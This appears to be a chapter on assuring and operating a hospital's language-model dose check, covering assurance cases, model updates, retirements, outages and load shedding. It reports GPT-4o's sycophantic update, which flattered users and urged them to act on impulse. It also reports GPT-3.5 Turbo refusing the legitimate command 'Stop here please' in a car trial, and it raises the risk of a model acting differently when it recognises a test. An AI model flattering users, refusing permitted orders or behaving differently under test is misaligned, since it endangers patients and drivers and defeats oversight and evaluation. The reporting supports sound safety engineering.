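| 3. Neither the general model nor the other two tasks can cancel a hold or change what the program reads | Account permissions, and failed attempts to get around them | Hospital | One administrator's account may override everything |
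| 4. The model's warnings help more than they distract | A trial on one ward that counts caught overdoses and false alarms | Hospital | Pharmacists may be more careful during a trial |
| 5. The model in use is the one the hospital tested | A fixed copy, or a contract and a version number in each reply | **Provider**, unless the hospital holds the weights | A request may go to a fallback model |
| 6. The model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test | The provider's audits and research on the model's internal workings | **Provider** | The audits may miss it |
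| 7. The hospital will hear about failures found elsewhere | A written agreement | **Provider** | The provider may not know of them |

The claim about limits follows the guard pattern. It depends only on claims 2 and 3 and a correct weight in the record, so it holds even if the provider is wrong about everything. The comparison with earlier practice is less secure, because if the model performs worse on the ward than in the trial, the pharmacists may rely on it for warnings it doesn't give.

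A design without the program would need the provider's claims for everything and far more testing of the model. Suppose the program catches nine in ten of the hospital's 730 dangerous prescriptions a year, leaving 73. If the model misses fewer than one in 100 of those, fewer than one a year gets past both. The hospital could support that miss rate with 300 test cases that the program can't catch, provided the model missed none of them. Without the program, the model would have to miss fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous prescriptions to do as well, and supporting that rate would take 3,000 test cases.

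Bloomfield and Rushby call the entries in the last column defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim. Before the case is finished, the hospital has to refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. It can refute the doubt about administrators by giving the two systems separate administrators. It will probably have to accept the doubt about the provider's audits, which is another reason the claim about limits should not depend on the model.

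They also separate measurements from the conclusions people want to draw from them. "The model caught all 300 test overdoses" is a measurement, whereas the useful claim is "The model misses fewer than one in 100 such overdoses on our wards." That claim also needs an argument that the test cases resemble what doctors on those wards prescribe. When people reason from a model's performance in everyday chat to its use in critical tasks, most of their errors happen at this step.

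An assurance case can also do harm, because a long document full of evidence looks reassuring. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. A review drew attention to this danger after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that little robust evidence shows that requiring safety cases makes industries safer, and that people adopt them largely because they seem sensible. The hospital can reduce the risk by asking somebody who didn't write the case to argue that the dose check is unsafe.

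### "Stop here please"

An assurance case may show that a system isn't ready. Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, reached that conclusion in June 2026 about cars that take spoken orders. Carmakers already use language models for harmless tasks such as voice control of entertainment, and some researchers want the models to help control the car too.

The team ran Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one program turns the driver's speech into text, a general model chooses an action, and a script carries it out. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking, and measured the time from speech to action.

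| Model | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds for the model alone | 105.1 seconds |

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 1.5 kilometres in 105 seconds. The team also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview but stopped using it because it was too slow.

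When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo created a hazard by replying that it could not assist with that request. The other three models chose to stop.

Feakins and colleagues drew up a safety argument for the hazard of delayed steering and noted where the evidence was insufficient. Response times were too long and too variable, and the researchers had no convincing way to show that a model would always obey a legitimate order.

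They present the experiment as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. They spoke the commands into a laptop microphone rather than in a moving car, and repeated them for each model, so the models sometimes received different text. All four models are now old, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was already very old when they tested it. The models' choices matched Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules 57–70% of the time, but a match doesn't show that a choice was correct. For example, the rules select a change to the left lane in response to "Please speed up".

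Testing 30 commands gives only a rough estimate of how often a model refuses. One refusal in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 600 to one in seven. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that refused none of the 30 could still refuse almost one command in ten.

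## Keeping the tiers sound through updates and outages

An assurance case describes one system at one time. The hospital's case for the dose check relies on the claim that the model in use is the one the hospital tested. That claim stops being true if the provider changes the model, or if the model becomes unavailable and something else replaces it.

The canteen chat, the letters and the dose check all depend on the same weights, so an update changes all three tiers on the same day unless the hospital has asked for a particular version or holds its own copy. Providers also have good commercial reasons to tune updates for the people who use the model most, few of whom are pharmacists.

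### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

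The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal (a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others). The new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

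The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In those five days the hospital would have checked 10,000 prescriptions, about ten of them dangerous.

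OpenAI's account doesn't cover drug doses, so we don't know how many overdoses this version would have missed. But a dose check is useful because it can contradict the doctor, and a model trained to be agreeable might accept a tenfold dose if the notes include "dose confirmed". The pharmacists might not complain, since they would mostly notice fewer interruptions.

A hospital can't assume a provider will hold back an update because one test got worse. OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when trials with users look good, but it released the August 2026 GPT-5.6 update despite a lower score on self-harm conversations.

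### What a two-point change means

In October 2025 OpenAI published scores from before and after another update, which it had made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut responses that fell short of the company's standard in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Most other safety scores rose too, but a few got slightly worse.

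| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, share of acceptable answers | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance, share of acceptable answers | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Extremism, share of acceptable answers | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

SimpleQA is a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. If each version had answered its own random sample of 4,000, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be

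√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 4,000) ≈ 0.011.

A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. The rise in hallucinations is 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real, but the fall in accuracy is 1.8, which is borderline. Both versions answered the same questions, which usually makes chance differences smaller than the formula suggests. But OpenAI rounded the scores to two digits, so the fall in accuracy could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03.

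A person using the chat would hardly notice a change of two percentage points, but it could matter in the dose check if the miss rate started low. If that rate rose from 1% to 3%, the model would miss three times as many overdoses. A test of general knowledge is weak evidence of how well the model checks morphine doses, though. It is also unclear whether the mental health training caused the change in the test score, because the two versions were seven weeks apart and may have differed in other ways.

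The large gains may also overstate the new models' improvement, because OpenAI built the two new tests around its existing models' failures. The hospital will bias its own comparison in the same way whenever it adds the current model's failures to its test set and then tries a new model.

### Changing the model one tier at a time

The hospital can manage updates with a five-step procedure.

1. **Fix the version.** The hospital's software asks for a dated version of the model, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and not for whichever one is newest. It records the version named in every reply.
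2. **List what changed.** This includes the weights, but also prompts, safeguards, reasoning settings, server software and the rules for sending requests. For example, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that its newer models reject requests that set "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. If the dose check's software sets it to zero, a change of model could make every request fail.
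3. **Rerun each tier's tests.** A new model starts again from zero, so the dose check needs its full set of test cases. The engineers should run the old and new versions on the same cases and have a pharmacist read every answer that changed. Two versions can each miss three overdoses in 300, but not the same three.
4. **Release to the trivial tier first.** The canteen chat gets the new version, then the letters, then the dose check.
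5. **Keep a way back.** The old version, its prompts and its settings stay ready for use, and someone on duty has the authority to restore them.

Trying the new version in the canteen first can reveal crashes, slow replies and badly formatted answers at little risk. It can't show that the version is safe for doses, since visitors might well have enjoyed even the sycophantic GPT-4o. The release should therefore stop if the canteen has a bad week, but it shouldn't speed up after a good one.

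Before switching the dose check to the new version, the hospital should run that version alongside the old one on real prescriptions, recording its warnings without showing them. In three weeks it would check 42,000 prescriptions, enough to count false alarms. Only about 42 of those prescriptions would be dangerous, and the conventional program would catch about 38 of them. The remaining four are far too few to measure how often the model misses an overdose, so the hospital still needs the test cases for that.

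Engineers should rehearse restoring an old version, because that can fail too. On July 25, 2026, a faulty configuration disrupted ChatGPT and the service that other companies' software uses (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers restored the old configuration within an hour. They also tried to block the faulty one, but a bug kept the block from working, and about 90 minutes later an automated system installed the faulty configuration again.

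A hospital that stays on one version also misses improvements. A service for distressed patients that stayed on the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would have missed a very large one. The procedure should therefore have a fast route for updates that correct a serious fault, with a shorter trial in the canteen but the same tests for the dose check.

### When the provider retires the fixed version

A hospital that rents its model can keep a fixed version only as long as the provider offers it. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to how many there are.

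| Access | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | GPT-5: notice on June 11, shutdown on December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, preview models | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: notice on November 5, 2026, shutdown on February 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on November 23, 2026, retirement on January 22, 2027 |

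OpenAI allows itself to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. It also lists only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without giving a reason. People who use a model through the ChatGPT app may get less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from the app on February 13, though other companies' software kept its access at that time.

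Sixty days is very tight. Suppose the hospital needs two weeks to adapt its prompts and rerun the tests, then runs the new model for one week in the canteen, two weeks on letters and three weeks silently on prescriptions. That takes 56 days if nothing goes wrong. After the retirement date, requests to a retired Anthropic model fail, so the hospital can no longer switch back to it.

The hospital can avoid this race by starting when a suitable successor appears, before the notice arrives. Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, such as November 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. A hospital that adopts a model soon after its release can usually plan on most of a year before it is retired. If the hospital rents the model through another company's cloud, it has to check that company's dates, because Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own.

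An organization should also keep its prompts and tests on its own computers. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts and its testing tools. Fine-tuned models are lost when their base model is retired, and from January 6, 2027 even existing customers can't start new training runs on OpenAI's self-service platform. A hospital that had fine-tuned a model on discharge letters there would then need another way to fine-tune a replacement.

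OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date. An open model on the hospital's own computers has no shutdown date, but the hospital is then responsible for noticing when the model has become outdated. In the EU, a forced change of model may also bring the dose check under the high-risk rules, because a significant change in its design would end any exemption it has.

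### Outages and the June 2026 withdrawal

Many outages start with routine maintenance. Late on June 9, 2025, an automatic operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. OpenAI reports that at the peak about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of requests from other companies' software failed. The worst period ran from 2 to 8 a.m. in California, most of the working day in Europe. Full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because the engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the connections.

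Smaller failures are common. The Next Web (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months, although many affected only one feature.

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had released them on June 9. Three days later the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on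 June 30, and access returned on July 1.

Spare hardware at Anthropic would not have helped its customers, but its other models kept working, so a hospital that had already tested Opus 4.8 could have switched to it. A hospital that followed the change procedure wouldn't yet have been using a three-day-old model for dose checks, but a government could issue the same kind of order about an older model.

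Fable 5 came back with the same name but different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A returning model therefore has to go through the tests again, even if its version number hasn't changed.

The longer an interruption lasts, the more protection the hospital needs. During a one-hour outage in the morning round, about 600 prescriptions would go without the general model's check. On the earlier assumptions, an average of 0.6 would be dangerous, and the conventional program would miss 0.06. Pharmacists can cover that hour by reading more carefully. If the model were withdrawn for 19 days, 38,000 prescriptions would go without its check, and the program would miss about four dangerous ones. Pharmacists can't read every patient's notes for three weeks, so the hospital would need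 another model.

### Preparing for lost capacity

Reserved capacity protects the dose check when other customers overload the service. AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* describes a reserved tier on Amazon Bedrock for work that can't tolerate downtime. The minimum reservation is 100,000 input tokens a minute. The hospital runs at most ten dose checks a minute, so if each uses 3,000 input tokens, it would pay for more than three times the 30,000 it needs at peak.

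The reserved tier aims for 99.5% uptime, which allows for 44 hours of downtime a year. The hospital handles about 3,650 prescriptions in that time. The cheaper priority tier puts a request ahead of ordinary ones, but it shares one allowance with the other unreserved tiers. If the canteen chat used up that allowance, a priority dose check would have to wait.

Shedding means refusing some requests so that others get through. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, describes a system that labels every request with one of four levels of criticality. Servers refuse the lowest level first. When one service calls another, the label goes with the request, so if the dose check looks up a document, that search gets the dose check's level. Google keeps criticality separate from urgency. Search suggestions that appear as somebody types have to be fast, but the server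 can drop them without much harm, and the canteen chat is similar.

Programs that repeat failed requests can make an overload worse. If every program tries each request up to three times, the load can almost triple. Google limits retries to 10% of each program's requests, which keeps the increase to about 10%.

A fallback model has to pass the dose check's tests with its own prompt and answer format before the hospital needs it. An untested fallback may be worse than none, because a pharmacist who sees the usual screen will assume the usual check was done. The hospital can keep the fallback model in working order by sending it a few real prescriptions every day.

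The fallback should also share as little as possible with the main model. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) describes a network mistake that affected Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models together for more than an hour. Using a second provider helps against this. If two services are each down 0.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down for about 13 minutes a year. The actual benefit is smaller because their failures are not fully independent.

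ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of September 3, 2026 (Walker, *Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026). A one-hour overlap would use up more than four years' allowance at 13 minutes a year. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reported that no company had linked the failures. But Grok's maker blamed its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners", so one site can evidently affect several companies. Notebookcheck (2026) recommends a model on the user's own hardware as the more dependable backup, but concedes that it won't match the large cloud models.

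As a last resort, the pharmacists read the notes themselves, and the screen shows "not checked by the model". The hospital needs enough pharmacists to do this, and they need practice. A monthly drill would show how many prescriptions they can handle.

### Losing 60% of capacity

Suppose the hospital has moved the letters and the canteen chat onto the dose check's private installation to use its idle capacity. The installation has five servers. One unit is the work needed for one dose check, and each server can do six units a minute, so together they can do 30 units a minute.

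At the morning peak, dose checks need 10 units a minute. Letters need 4, because doctors request one every three minutes and each takes 12 units. The canteen chat needs 6. Together they use 20 of the 30 units available each minute. Then a power failure stops three of the five servers, leaving 12 units a minute.

| Task | Needed per minute | Served without shedding | Served with shedding |
|---|---|---|---|
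| C: dose checks | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| B: discharge letters | 4 | 2.4 | 2 |
| A: canteen chat | 6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 12 |

Without load shedding, every task gets 60% of what it needs, and four dose checks a minute go unanswered. That is 240 an hour, before any retries add to the load.

Closing the canteen chat isn't enough because the other two tasks still need 14 units, so the software also halves the rate of letters. Visitors get the fixed replies and book rooms by button. Letters for patients whose medicines have changed go first, and doctors who can't wait write theirs by hand.

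Even this leaves little margin. If prescriptions arrive at random, averaging ten a minute, more than 12 will arrive in about one minute in five, and some will have to wait. The servers must also be able to interrupt a letter, because each letter occupies a server for two minutes and two started together could hold up every dose check for that long. The hospital has to test the act of switching, as with mode changes in embedded scheduling. It also sets a maximum wait, after which the prescription goes to the fallback model.

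If a fourth server failed, six units would remain, and four dose checks a minute would need the fallback. If the fallback were down too, the hospital would reserve the six units for the most dangerous drugs, such as opioids, insulin and blood thinners. Pharmacists would have to check the other four prescriptions a minute. At two minutes per check, that would keep eight pharmacists busy without a break. A hospital with only four pharmacists to spare would have to delay the less urgent drugs.

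Suppose the fourth server keeps running and the morning round ends after an hour, with three servers still down. Dose checks drop to about one a minute, and ten letters are waiting, needing 120 units of work. The two working servers can clear this backlog in about 17 minutes while keeping up with new requests if the canteen chat stays closed, but they need two hours if it reopens at once. The hospital should therefore reopen the chat last. It should also run every prescription that missed its check through the model as soon as there is capacity, because some of those patients will still be taking the drug.
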